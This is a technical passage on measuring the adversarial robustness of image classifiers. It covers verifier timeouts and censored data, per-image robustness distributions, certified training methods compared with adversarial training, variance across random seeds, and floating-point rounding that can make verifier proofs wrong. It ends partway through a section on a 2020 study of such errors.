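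Results can change between papers even when the method has the same name. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reran two older methods, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, so that newer hardware would not distort the comparison. β-CROWN certified more images than before on all seven networks, by up to two percentage points, for a total of 14 more network-image pairs. GCP-CROWN certified six fewer pairs overall, and its result on the MNIST network fell from 72.0% to 70.5%. A difference of a point or two between certified accuracies in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. A report of certified accuracy should name the verifier and its version, the settings, the hardware, the time limit and the exact images.

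### Timeouts are not random

In the comparison of solvers, GLPK failed on 380 images. Gurobi later resolved all of them and found 88 unsafe and 292 safe. The unsafe share was thus 23% among the images GLPK left unresolved, but only 3.6% among those it resolved. Dropping the 380 would therefore understate the error, giving 3.6% instead of the true 4.38%.

On the MNIST network from the reused suite, dropping images instead made the network look less robust than it is. This is probably because PGD had already removed the images that were easy to break, leaving the verifier with mostly safe ones. GLPK had to find the adversarial examples itself and missed some that PGD found. The direction of the bias thus depends on what ran before the verifier, and no standard correction can remove it.

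Averages of minimal distortion have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues ran l∞ searches for the same 90 pairs of image and wrong label on their ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their figures allow three estimates of how much adversarial training increased the distance.

| Searches included | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that finished on each network | 0.038 (38 searches) | 0.193 (81 searches) | 5.1 |
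| Those that finished on both | 0.039 (35 searches) | 0.165 (35 searches) | 4.2 |
| All, using the closest example found where a search timed out | 0.061 (90 searches) | 0.203 (90 searches) | 3.3 |

The first ratio is too high because it compares different sets of pairs. On the ordinary network, the searches Reluplex finished were mostly those with short distances. In the 52 unfinished ones, the closest known adversarial examples were twice as far away on average. Leaving out these 52 lowers the ordinary network's mean much more than leaving out nine lowers the other network's.

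The second ratio uses the same 35 pairs for both networks, so it is a fair comparison for those pairs. But they are not typical of all 90, because they include only pairs that were easy to search on the ordinary network. The third ratio covers every pair but replaces unknown distances with upper bounds. This may make both means too high, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

None of the three is a guaranteed bound on the ratio for all 90 pairs, but the same data provide one. The ordinary network's mean is at most 0.061, and the adversarially trained network's mean is at least 0.17, even if all nine of its unfinished distances were zero. Adversarial training therefore increased the mean distance by a factor of at least 2.8. The corresponding upper limit is about 13, but it is loose because it allows for all 52 unfinished distances on the ordinary network to be zero.

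The distances that Reluplex had proved safe before it timed out could have narrowed this range, but the published averages don't include them. For example, if those distances averaged 0.03 over the 52 unfinished searches, the ratio would be at most about 6.

### Drawing two curves

An unfinished search for a minimal distortion gives what statisticians call an interval-censored value, one known only to lie between two limits. The start of an illness is interval-censored, for example, if the patient was healthy at one check-up and ill at the next. For the minimal distortion, the lower limit is the largest ε at which the verifier proved the image safe, and the upper limit is the distance to the closest known adversarial example. If no adversarial example is known, there is no upper limit.

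Five invented images show how to turn such intervals into a graph of robust accuracy.

| Image | Proved safe up to | Closest known adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| A | no proof | 0 (misclassified before any change) |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.10 | none |

The lower curve shows, at each ε, the share of images proved safe up to at least ε. The upper curve shows the share with no known adversarial example within ε. At ε = 0.07, the lower curve is at 40% (D and E) and the upper curve is at 60% (C, D and E). At ε = 0.10, the lower curve is at 20% (E) and the upper curve is at 40% (C and E). The exact curve lies between the two everywhere, and the vertical gap between the lower and upper curves at any ε is the share of images unresolved at that ε.

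The intervals also bound the median distortion, which lies between 0.06, the median of the lower limits, and 0.09, the median of the upper limits. The mean has no upper bound because image E has no upper limit. The median is therefore the safer summary when some searches find no adversarial example.

Statistical methods can estimate a single curve from interval-censored data, but the usual ones assume that an interval's limits give no information about the value except that it lies between them. Patients' check-ups may meet this condition if the dates are fixed in advance, but a verifier's timeouts probably do not, because queries just below the minimal distortion can be among the slowest. An image that times out at ε = 0.1 is more likely than others to have its nearest adversarial example close to 0.1. Replacing each interval with its midpoint would also add an unsupported assumption. The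 two curves need no assumption about where in its interval each distance lies.

Drawing both curves requires both limits for every image. If a study publishes only the critical ε of each image, readers can draw only the lower curve, and they cannot tell whether a low value means that an adversarial example is nearby or that the verifier ran out of time.

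## How robustness varies from image to image

Some images are far more robust than others on the same network. On one MNIST network with six hidden layers, a verifier could prove the most fragile training image safe only up to ε = 0.001, while the average for 97 images was 0.071. Robust accuracy at a single ε doesn't show this spread. Bosman and colleagues therefore studied the full distribution of critical ε values, where an image's critical ε is the largest tested limit at which a verifier proves it safe.

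### Rankings that reverse

The researchers tested twelve fully connected MNIST networks that verification studies often use, all with ordinary training, on the first 100 training and 100 test images. Excluding images that a network misclassified left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they ran their parallel halving search, which tests limits 0.002 apart. In 61 pairs, queries close to the minimal distortion ran out of time or memory. In the others, the critical ε is within 0.002 of the minimal distortion.

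Which network is more robust can depend on ε. At ε = 0.012, a network with two layers of 512 units was robust on all the training images it classified correctly, while a network with three layers of 1,024 units was robust on 93% of those it classified correctly. At ε = 0.04, the two-layer network was robust on 49% and the three-layer network on 66%. The two-layer network's robustness values lie close together, with a minimum of 0.013 and a mean of 0.042. The three-layer network has a lower minimum, 0.005, but a higher mean, 0.073.

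A larger sample supports only part of this reversal. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the same two networks on 1,000 images. At ε = 0.04, the three-layer network led by 71.9% to 40.4%. At 0.012, the two-layer network led by only 94.8% to 93.9%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Random choices made during training can also decide a ranking. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes those choices. The networks had nearly identical ordinary accuracy, about 99.5%, but their certified robustness varied widely. At ε = 0.007, a complete verifier with five minutes per query certified an average of 54% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9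 percentage points between networks.

The spread is so large partly because the average falls steeply around this ε, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. At that rate, a shift of 0.001 in each image's critical ε is enough to change certified accuracy by 29 points. Timeouts may add to the variation, since they count against certified accuracy. Still, the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. Each of the twelve networks that Bosman and colleagues measured comes from a single training run, so the differences between them may be due as much to the random seed as to the architecture.

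### The shape of the distribution

Bosman and colleagues report that for 11 of the 12 networks, the critical ε values fit a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Most values are fairly small, and a few are much larger. If a network's values follow this distribution, two numbers describe its robustness at every ε, and a small sample is enough to estimate them.

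The log-normal shape was checked with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the measured and log-normal curves for the share of values below each ε. The test rejects the log-normal shape if the largest vertical gap between the curves is too big to put down to chance. With 100 images, the gap must exceed about 13.6 percentage points at the usual 5% level, so many shapes that are not log-normal would pass. If the log-normal curve was fitted to the same images, this threshold is too lenient, because fitting pulls the curve towards the data. The corrected threshold is about nine points.

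The single rejection is weak evidence too. Even if all twelve distributions were log-normal, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 46% of the time.

When Bosman and colleagues tried 400 other training images on five of the networks, the log-normal shape no longer passed the test of fit. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. But on a network with a typical spread, the grid moves the curve by about three points at most, which is below the threshold of 6.8 for 400 images. A simpler explanation is that with four times as many images, the test can detect a gap half as large. The log-normal curve may be a useful approximation for these networks, but the evidence does not show that it is the true shape.

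In an earlier study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested 34 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and concluded instead that the values often follow a normal distribution, which has no long tail on one side. They report that 25 networks passed the normality test and nine failed, although 12 of the p-values they list are below their stated threshold of 0.05.

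The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier for the 34 networks, so their values are certified radii. On the one small network where they also computed exact values, the nonzero certified radii ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact values. Because this ratio varies from image to image, certified radii can have a different distribution from exact distances. The exact values for that network failed the test for normality, so they do not contradict Bosman and colleagues. Fitting both shapes to the same exact distances would be a more direct test.

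Bosman and colleagues suggest that the log-normal shape may come from the network's gradients, which other researchers have found to be nearly log-normal. If a network is linear near an image, the l∞ distance to a change of label is the correct logit's lead divided by the sum of the absolute values of the components of the lead's gradient. If that sum were log-normal and the lead were the same for every image, the distance would be log-normal too. But the lead also varies between images, and Bosman and colleagues do not settle what causes the shape.

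### Training images and test images

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images in their distance to the nearest adversarial example on any of the twelve networks, even though training adjusts a network to its training images and so might have increased their distance. They concluded that the distribution of these distances on training images is enough to judge a network's robustness.

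With just under 100 images in each group, the test rejects only if the two curves differ by almost 20 percentage points somewhere, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference. The mean critical ε was lower on test images for ten networks and equal for two. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it would be if the networks had been tested on separate sets of images. Every network was tested on nearly the same images, so one unusually fragile set of test images would lower all the means together.

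In the sample of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, the two sets differed significantly in robustness on the two-layer network, but not on the other two networks tested. Within individual digit classes, at least seven of the 30 comparisons between training and test images were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. Training and test images therefore do differ in robustness, though probably only slightly.

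### Which images are fragile

An image that is fragile on one network is only somewhat more likely to be fragile on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε on each network and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images across all pairs of networks. A correlation of 0.39 means that one network's ranking accounts for only about 15% of the variation in another's.

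Across pairs of networks, the correlation on training images ranged from 0.18, for the two-layer and three-layer networks above, to 0.82, for two networks with five hidden layers of 100 and 200 units. It tended to be higher between networks with similar architectures. For one pair, the correlation was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes networks respond similarly to one another on the training images but has less effect on test images. The averages come from only 100 images of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to which images they used.

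Two networks that are equally fragile on an image may still give its nearest adversarial examples different wrong labels, as Bosman and colleagues also observed. A set of hard images chosen using one network is therefore a poor test of another. This makes it harder to choose the representative set of images that Carlini and colleagues wanted for evaluating defenses.

Robustness also depends on the class. The 1,000-image study tested three of the twelve networks on 100 images of each digit. Most pairs of digits had significantly different robustness distributions on the same network, and one network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit. A network can therefore have higher overall robust accuracy than another but be less robust on the class that matters most.

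Some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign is in more danger than one that mistakes it for a 120 km/h sign. Bosman and colleagues measured how far images of a 9 could change before a network labelled them as each of the other digits, 0 to 8. The distances differed significantly between most target digits. For the target 6 on the two-layer network, the distances fell into three clusters, which nobody has explained.

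Images that a network misclassifies tend to lie close to a decision boundary. For images classified by a small convolutional MNIST network, Liu and colleagues computed the largest radius within which an incomplete verifier could prove that the label, right or wrong, stays the same. The radius was below 0.01 for 75% of the misclassified images but only 3% of the correctly classified ones. They proposed rejecting inputs with a small radius, which would also catch adversarial examples just past the boundary. An attacker who knows about the check can try to push them further past the boundary.

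### Adversarial training and larger networks

Bosman and colleagues then measured networks trained adversarially with the single-step attack or PGD. These included convolutional networks and networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The team used 100 training and 100 test images per dataset and tested CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images in steps of 1/255.

Adversarial training made the fully connected MNIST networks much more robust. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the mean critical ε on test images rose from 0.031 to 0.174 with single-step training and to 0.268 with PGD training. For the three-layer network, it rose from 0.073 to 0.223 and 0.290, respectively.

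These means leave out misclassified images, which favours less accurate networks. The three-layer network classified all 100 test images correctly after single-step training but only 77 after PGD training. Counting misclassified images as having a distance of zero makes both means 0.223, which removes PGD's advantage.

On most of the larger networks, the verifier left many searches unfinished. Each cell below first gives the share of correctly classified test images for which unfinished searches left the critical ε uncertain. It then gives the average gap between the critical ε and the smallest limit at which the verifier found an adversarial example. If every search had finished, the gap would be 0.002 for MNIST and 0.004 for the other datasets.

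| Network | Ordinary training | Single-step training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 256 | 5%, 0.002 | 31%, 0.003 | 35%, 0.003 |
| MNIST, three layers of 1,024 | 19%, 0.003 | 36%, 0.003 | 31%, 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 5,000 units | 76%, 0.012 | not tested | 98%, 0.037 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8,000 units | 78%, 0.016 | not tested | 100%, 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, five layers of 256 | 25%, 0.005 | 66%, 0.019 | 67%, 0.005 |
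| Traffic signs, six layers of 1,024 | 63%, 0.010 | 76%, 0.028 | 85%, 0.029 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional, 221,000 units | 85%, 0.016 | 90%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.048 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional, 260,000 units | 86%, 0.013 | 99%, 0.031 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, six layers of 1,024 | 74%, 0.008 | 83%, 0.017 | 91%, 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,000 units | 61%, 0.007 | 98%, 0.024 | 98%, 0.046 |
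| CIFAR-10, residual, 14,000 units | 31%, 0.004 | 63%, 0.027 | not reported |

The CIFAR-10 shares include images for which the verifier resolved no queries. These made up 19% to 30% of the images for networks with ordinary training and 47% to 62% for networks with adversarial training. The average gaps exclude these images. Bosman and colleagues dropped the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis.

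Adversarial training usually made the searches harder. On the smallest MNIST network, the number of timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with single-step training and to 178 with PGD. Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite on their 72-unit network, where Reluplex finished more than twice as many l∞ searches after adversarial training. The two studies used different networks and verifiers, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

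The gaps also limit what we can conclude from the means. Adding the average gap to the mean critical ε gives an upper limit on the mean minimal distortion of the images with answers. For the 5,000-unit convolutional network, that mean lies between 0.138 and 0.150 after ordinary training and between 0.159 and 0.196 after PGD training, so robustness on these images rose. For the six-layer traffic-sign network, it lies between 0.007 and 0.017 after ordinary training and between 0.015 and 0.044 after PGD training. These ranges overlap, so a rise is likely but unproven.

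The log-normal shape mostly disappeared on MNIST. The test rejected it on test images for all four adversarially trained fully connected networks and for both convolutional networks with ordinary training. A long right tail is hardly possible when the mean is 0.29, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The pattern was reversed on the fully connected traffic-sign networks, where the test rejected the shape for both networks with ordinary training but for only one of the four with adversarial training. Because so many searches were unfinished, however, these results may reflect where the verifier stopped rather than where the adversarial examples are.

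### One number for the fragile images

A full distribution is hard to compare, and a mean gives little information about the most fragile images. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose that the user choose an acceptable failure rate σ instead of an ε, where σ is the share of correctly classified images that may be unsafe. The reported value, the robustness margin, is the ε at which exactly that share is unsafe. For σ = 5%, 95% of the correctly classified images are safe within this margin.

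Two methods estimate the margin. The first sorts the critical ε values and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. With 100 images and σ = 5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from the second smallest value to the eleventh smallest. Small samples are unreliable, because even the smallest of 20 values lies above the true margin 36% of the time. The second method fits a log-normal distribution to all the values and reads the margin from the fitted curve.

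Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three of the twelve MNIST networks by repeatedly drawing samples from about 1,000 measured values. The log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the sorting method needed at least 200. With too few images, the results of both methods were usually inconclusive rather than wrong. The log-normal method's ability to use fewer images depends on the log-normal curve being accurate among the most fragile images, which is doubtful for the adversarially trained MNIST networks.

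At σ = 5%, the two-layer and three-layer networks have about the same margin, even though the three-layer network has a much higher mean. This comparison leaves out misclassified images. Counting them would reduce the three-layer network's margin to zero, because it misclassified 65 of the 1,000 test images, which is more than 5%. The two-layer network misclassified only 25, so its margin would stay positive.

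## Networks trained to be certifiable, checked by complete verifiers

Complete verifiers often run out of time on networks trained only for accuracy or against attacks. Certified training makes proofs easier because its loss includes a bound on the worst case. On the best networks trained this way, a complete verifier leaves at most a few percent of the test images undecided. Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

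### Putting a bound into the loss

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input that PGD finds. The simplest form of certified training, interval bound propagation (IBP), lowers the loss at the worst outputs that interval arithmetic allows. It describes the possible values in each layer by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

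and the ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. The ranges of the logits give the smallest lead that the correct label might have, and the training loss uses this value in place of the real lead. IBP needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

The one-input network from earlier shows how the two losses differ. At ε = 0.25, its smallest lead is 0.3. An attack that moves right from 0 finds a lead of 0.5, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.7. The loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead, is 0.47 for the attack, 0.55 for the true worst case and 1.10 for the interval bound. Adversarial training would reduce the 0.47 and IBP the 1.10, although both are meant to reduce the 0.55.

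Networks trained on interval bounds alone are easy to verify but inaccurate, because the loss also penalises them for adversarial examples that do not exist. Newer methods combine the bound with an attack. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss,

with α between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.13 would give the true worst-case loss. Nobody knows the right value for a real network, so researchers find a good one by trial. CC-IBP averages the leads instead of the losses. SABR runs PGD first and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point that PGD finds. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest.

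### Why the training loss cannot be the test

A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. Interval arithmetic can still certify the trained network, but it may fail to prove most of the network's robustness. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated how much wider the interval bounds are than the tightest possible ones. At small ε, networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had looser interval bounds, and the best networks' bounds were many times too wide. Ranking the networks by interval bounds could therefore put them in the wrong order.

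A certificate that takes little compute can also lead to the wrong training settings. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, raising the weight of one loss term first increased certified accuracy and then reduced it. The accuracy proved by interval and linear bounds peaked at a lower weight than the accuracy proved by branch and bound.

Complete verification is slow even on these networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that verifying one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 took three days, ten times as long as training it. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore use a fast incomplete certificate while they search for good settings and a complete verifier only for the final score.

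### The gap between proof and attack

For the CTBench library, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method, tuned each method's settings, and ran a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and the loss still includes an interval bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* presents CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, in which the student learns to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist's certified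 accuracy was 64.60% with the adversarially trained teacher and 62.52% with an ordinary one.

The table compares these methods with PGD adversarial training. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs, and the others come from single networks. The last column is accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset, ε and training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
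|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, PGD | 88.67% | none of 10 images | 72.41% | unknown |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% | 6.19 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD | 78.71% | none of 10 images | 35.93% | unknown |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61 |
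| CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% | 1.35 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, PGD | 46.78% | none of 10 images | 33.16% | unknown |
| IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 19.84% | 0.02 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% | 0.76 |
| CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% | 32.30% | 4.69 |
| AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

The attack is AutoAttack in every row except IBP and MTL-IBP, where Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the verifier's search for adversarial examples. The gap in those two rows should therefore be almost entirely unresolved images. In the CC-Dist and AD-CERT rows, the gap may also include vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed.

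On TinyImageNet, IBP has a gap of only two images in 10,000, but its certified accuracy is the lowest of the four certified methods. The newer methods have wider gaps because they rely more on the attack, but more images can be proved safe for the networks they train. AD-CERT gives the interval loss a weight of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but only 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. Its gap is narrowest at 8/255, but the student there is 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on unaltered images, compared with 9 points at 2/255, 7 on TinyImageNet and less than one on MNIST.

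For the networks trained with PGD, we can infer little about the whole test set from a failure to certify any of ten images. Even if a quarter of all images were provable, a random sample of ten would include no provable image about 6% of the time. On the first 500 TinyImageNet test images, the teacher that CC-Dist used, a different adversarially trained network, had a certified accuracy of 17.4%, and the student had 32.6%.

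### More robust, or only easier to prove robust?

A certified network is provably more robust than an adversarially trained one if its certified accuracy exceeds the other network's accuracy under attack. This happens on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The PGD-trained network in CTBench has an accuracy of 93.83% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is at most that. The TAPS network has a certified accuracy of 93.95% and the AD-CERT network 93.98%, so both are more robust than the PGD-trained network on this test set. The margins are only 12 and 15 images, and retraining any of the networks could reverse the order. A network trained with EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reaches 95.02% under attack, so it is unknown whether it is more or less robust than the certified ones.

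On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84% is nine images below the PGD-trained network's upper limit of 35.93%. SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, so it is provably more robust than that PGD-trained network. Its design ensures that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so if the top logit leads by more than 2ε, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction. EDAC reaches 42.48% under attack, which again leaves the comparison open.

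The PGD-trained network is the better choice at 8/255 for anyone who does not need a proof. It does about as well under attack as the certified ReLU networks, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 25 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's.

The adversarially trained networks are probably more robust at the smaller perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under attack is 72.41% for the PGD-trained network and 68.39% for AD-CERT. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the PGD-trained network's figure may overstate it by more. Mao and colleagues sampled points around MNIST images and found about three times as many ReLUs switching on or off in the EDAC network as in the IBP network at ε = 0.1. More switching can make the gradient a poorer guide for PGD.

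Still, AD-CERT could be the more robust of the two only if AutoAttack had missed more than 400 vulnerable images on the PGD-trained network. Errors that large seem uncommon on such networks. On four of the six CIFAR-10 networks in the suite that verifier developers reuse, PGD accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points above the best certified accuracy. Certified training at 2/255 therefore seems to produce networks that are easier to verify than adversarially trained ones but somewhat less robust. They are still much more robust than networks trained in the ordinary way.

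### How much of the progress is tuning

Differences between certified training methods are often smaller than the effect of tuning one of them. In CTBench, better tuning and corrected code raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 to 55.99%, from 52.85% in earlier work. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method had appeared to reduce certified error by about 8% relative to IBP, but the advantage fell to about 2.5% after Mao and colleagues tuned both.

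A method's score can also fall when someone else runs it. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 averaged 64.43% in its original paper. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trained it with AD-CERT's settings and a different teacher, and reported 59.80%, against 65.20% for AD-CERT. The paper acknowledges that more tuning might close part of this gap. CC-Dist did better under AutoAttack, with 69.97% against 68.38%, so the test does not show which network is more robust.

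Choosing settings on the test images is another problem because the settings may suit those images by chance. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* states that it tuned on the evaluation sets, as earlier work had done. The resulting bias is probably small with 10,000 images, but many of the reported gains are also small.

Ranking methods by certified accuracy alone also hides the trade-off with ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist has higher ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing whole trade-off curves. For each method, they search automatically for settings at which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. With these settings, most methods exceeded their published results. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.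 Recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger ε.

### How much depends on the random seed

Retraining the same network with another random seed can change its certified accuracy too. The largest reported effect is in Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks, whose certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

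The contrast between these two figures is partly due to the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which forces the ordinary accuracies close together. Some networks may therefore have trained for longer than others, which could affect how robust they are or how easy they are to verify.

The more serious problem is that images on which the verifier timed out after five minutes count the same as images with adversarial examples, and Le and Cao do not report how many of each there were.

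Timeouts probably account for much of the spread. The networks had ordinary training, and an ε of 0.007 is less than two 8-bit grey levels. On the other MNIST networks with ordinary training discussed above, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was much larger, roughly 0.03 to 0.15. Robustness alone is also unlikely to explain the steep fall in average certified accuracy between ε = 0.006 and 0.008. For about 60% of the images, the distance to the nearest adversarial example would have to lie in that narrow range, whereas the distances measured on other networks vary far more. A time limit could easily cause the fall, because more ReLUs become unstable around every image as ε grows, and many searches can become too slow at about the same ε.

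The high correlation between the two halves of the test set does not separate the explanations, because a truly fragile network would do badly on both halves, and so would a network with many unstable ReLUs.

Le and Cao chose five minutes because the same verifier solved few further problems after that time in a verification competition. This suggests that a somewhat longer limit would not have changed the result much, but many images may still have been unresolved. Running PGD on all ten networks at ε = 0.007 would be a simple check. If it broke almost no images on any of them, most of the spread would probably come from the verifier. The spread matters to someone who needs a proof within five minutes, whatever its cause, but 28.9 points is probably far too high as a measure of how much robustness itself varies between seeds.

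The second experiment has a different weakness, a test set of only 100 images. Le and Cao trained ten networks to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, and tested them at limits from 0.0003 to 0.0009, less than a quarter of a grey level. At five of the six limits, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 6.3 points. With so few images, networks that were equally robust overall could differ by four or five points through chance alone. Chance would also explain why the correlation between the two halves of the test set was only 0.31. At the largest limit the standard deviation was 11.8 points, which is too much for the small test set to explain.

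Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains in certified robustness that eleven papers reported without confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, well below 28.9, and they conclude that such gains are unconvincing. But the comparison is unfair because the papers develop methods for making networks certifiable, and some use certificates that do not involve a complete verifier. The spread among conventionally trained networks, at a limit where certified accuracy is falling steeply, is weak evidence about the spread among networks trained to be certifiable at the tested limit.

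Direct measurements on certified networks give far smaller spreads. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports these certified accuracies over three seeds:

| Training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 35.78% ± 0.15 |
| CC-Dist | 34.68% ± 0.32 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.05% ± 0.90 |

Even the largest of these spreads is about a thirtieth of 28.9 points. For CC-Dist, the 95% confidence intervals for six-run averages ranged from ±0.21 to ±0.50 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which implies standard deviations between runs of about the same size.

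Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images, even when trained with different methods. Mao and colleagues compared six certified MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. The verifier failed to certify about 620 of the 10,000 test images on each network, and 452 images failed on all six. If the failures had been independent, almost no images would have failed on all six.

Le and Cao's advice to report confidence intervals is still sound, because the gains in certified training are also small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* lists earlier gains in certified accuracy of 0.14 to 2.59 points, each based on a single training run. A gain of 0.14 points could easily be due to the random seed. CC-Dist's gain over CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is better supported, with averages of 64.43% ± 0.24 and 63.51% ± 0.25 over six runs. At 8/255, the averages were 35.05% ± 0.50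 and 34.89% ± 0.39, a difference that could be chance.

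## When the verifier's answer is wrong

Measured robust accuracy is exact only if the verifier's answers are correct. One false proof of safety makes certified accuracy too high, possibly higher than the true robust accuracy. A false proof can occur because verification usually assumes exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round, or because the verifier's code has a bug.

### The order of addition

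Neural networks usually compute in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven decimal digits of each number and rounds after every operation. It can store the whole number 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217, which rounds down to 16,777,216. Suppose the correct label's lead over the best wrong one is the sum of four terms:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

The exact answer is 0.5, so the network is right. A computer's answer depends on the order in which it adds the terms.

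| Order | Running total in 32 bits | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 16,777,216, then 16,777,216, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The two large terms first | 16,777,216, then 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |

In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 0.5. The example uses large numbers only to make it easy to read. Dividing every term by 16,777,216 turns the large terms into 1 and −1, and the lead still changes sign, between about 0.00000003 and −0.00000003.

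A unit in a network may add hundreds of products, and the rounding error depends on the order in which it adds them. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of images the computer handles at once. Some libraries also use the Winograd method, which speeds up convolutions by rearranging the calculation but makes larger rounding errors. The same weights therefore give slightly different functions on different machines, and a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for any of those functions.

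The verifier rounds too. MILP solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by less than a small tolerance, and they let a binary variable differ slightly from 0 or 1. If a ReLU's binary variable a is 0.00001 instead of 0 and its upper bound u is 1,000, the constraint y ≤ u·a allows an output of 0.01 from a ReLU that should be off. These tolerances tend to produce false adversarial examples. A rounding error in a bound can instead make the solver miss a real adversarial example by discarding the branch that contains it.

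### Adversarial examples for images declared safe

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images that a complete verifier wrongly declares safe. They used MIPVerify, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, on small convolutional networks for MNIST (ε = 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 2/255). The networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, with five implementations of convolution.

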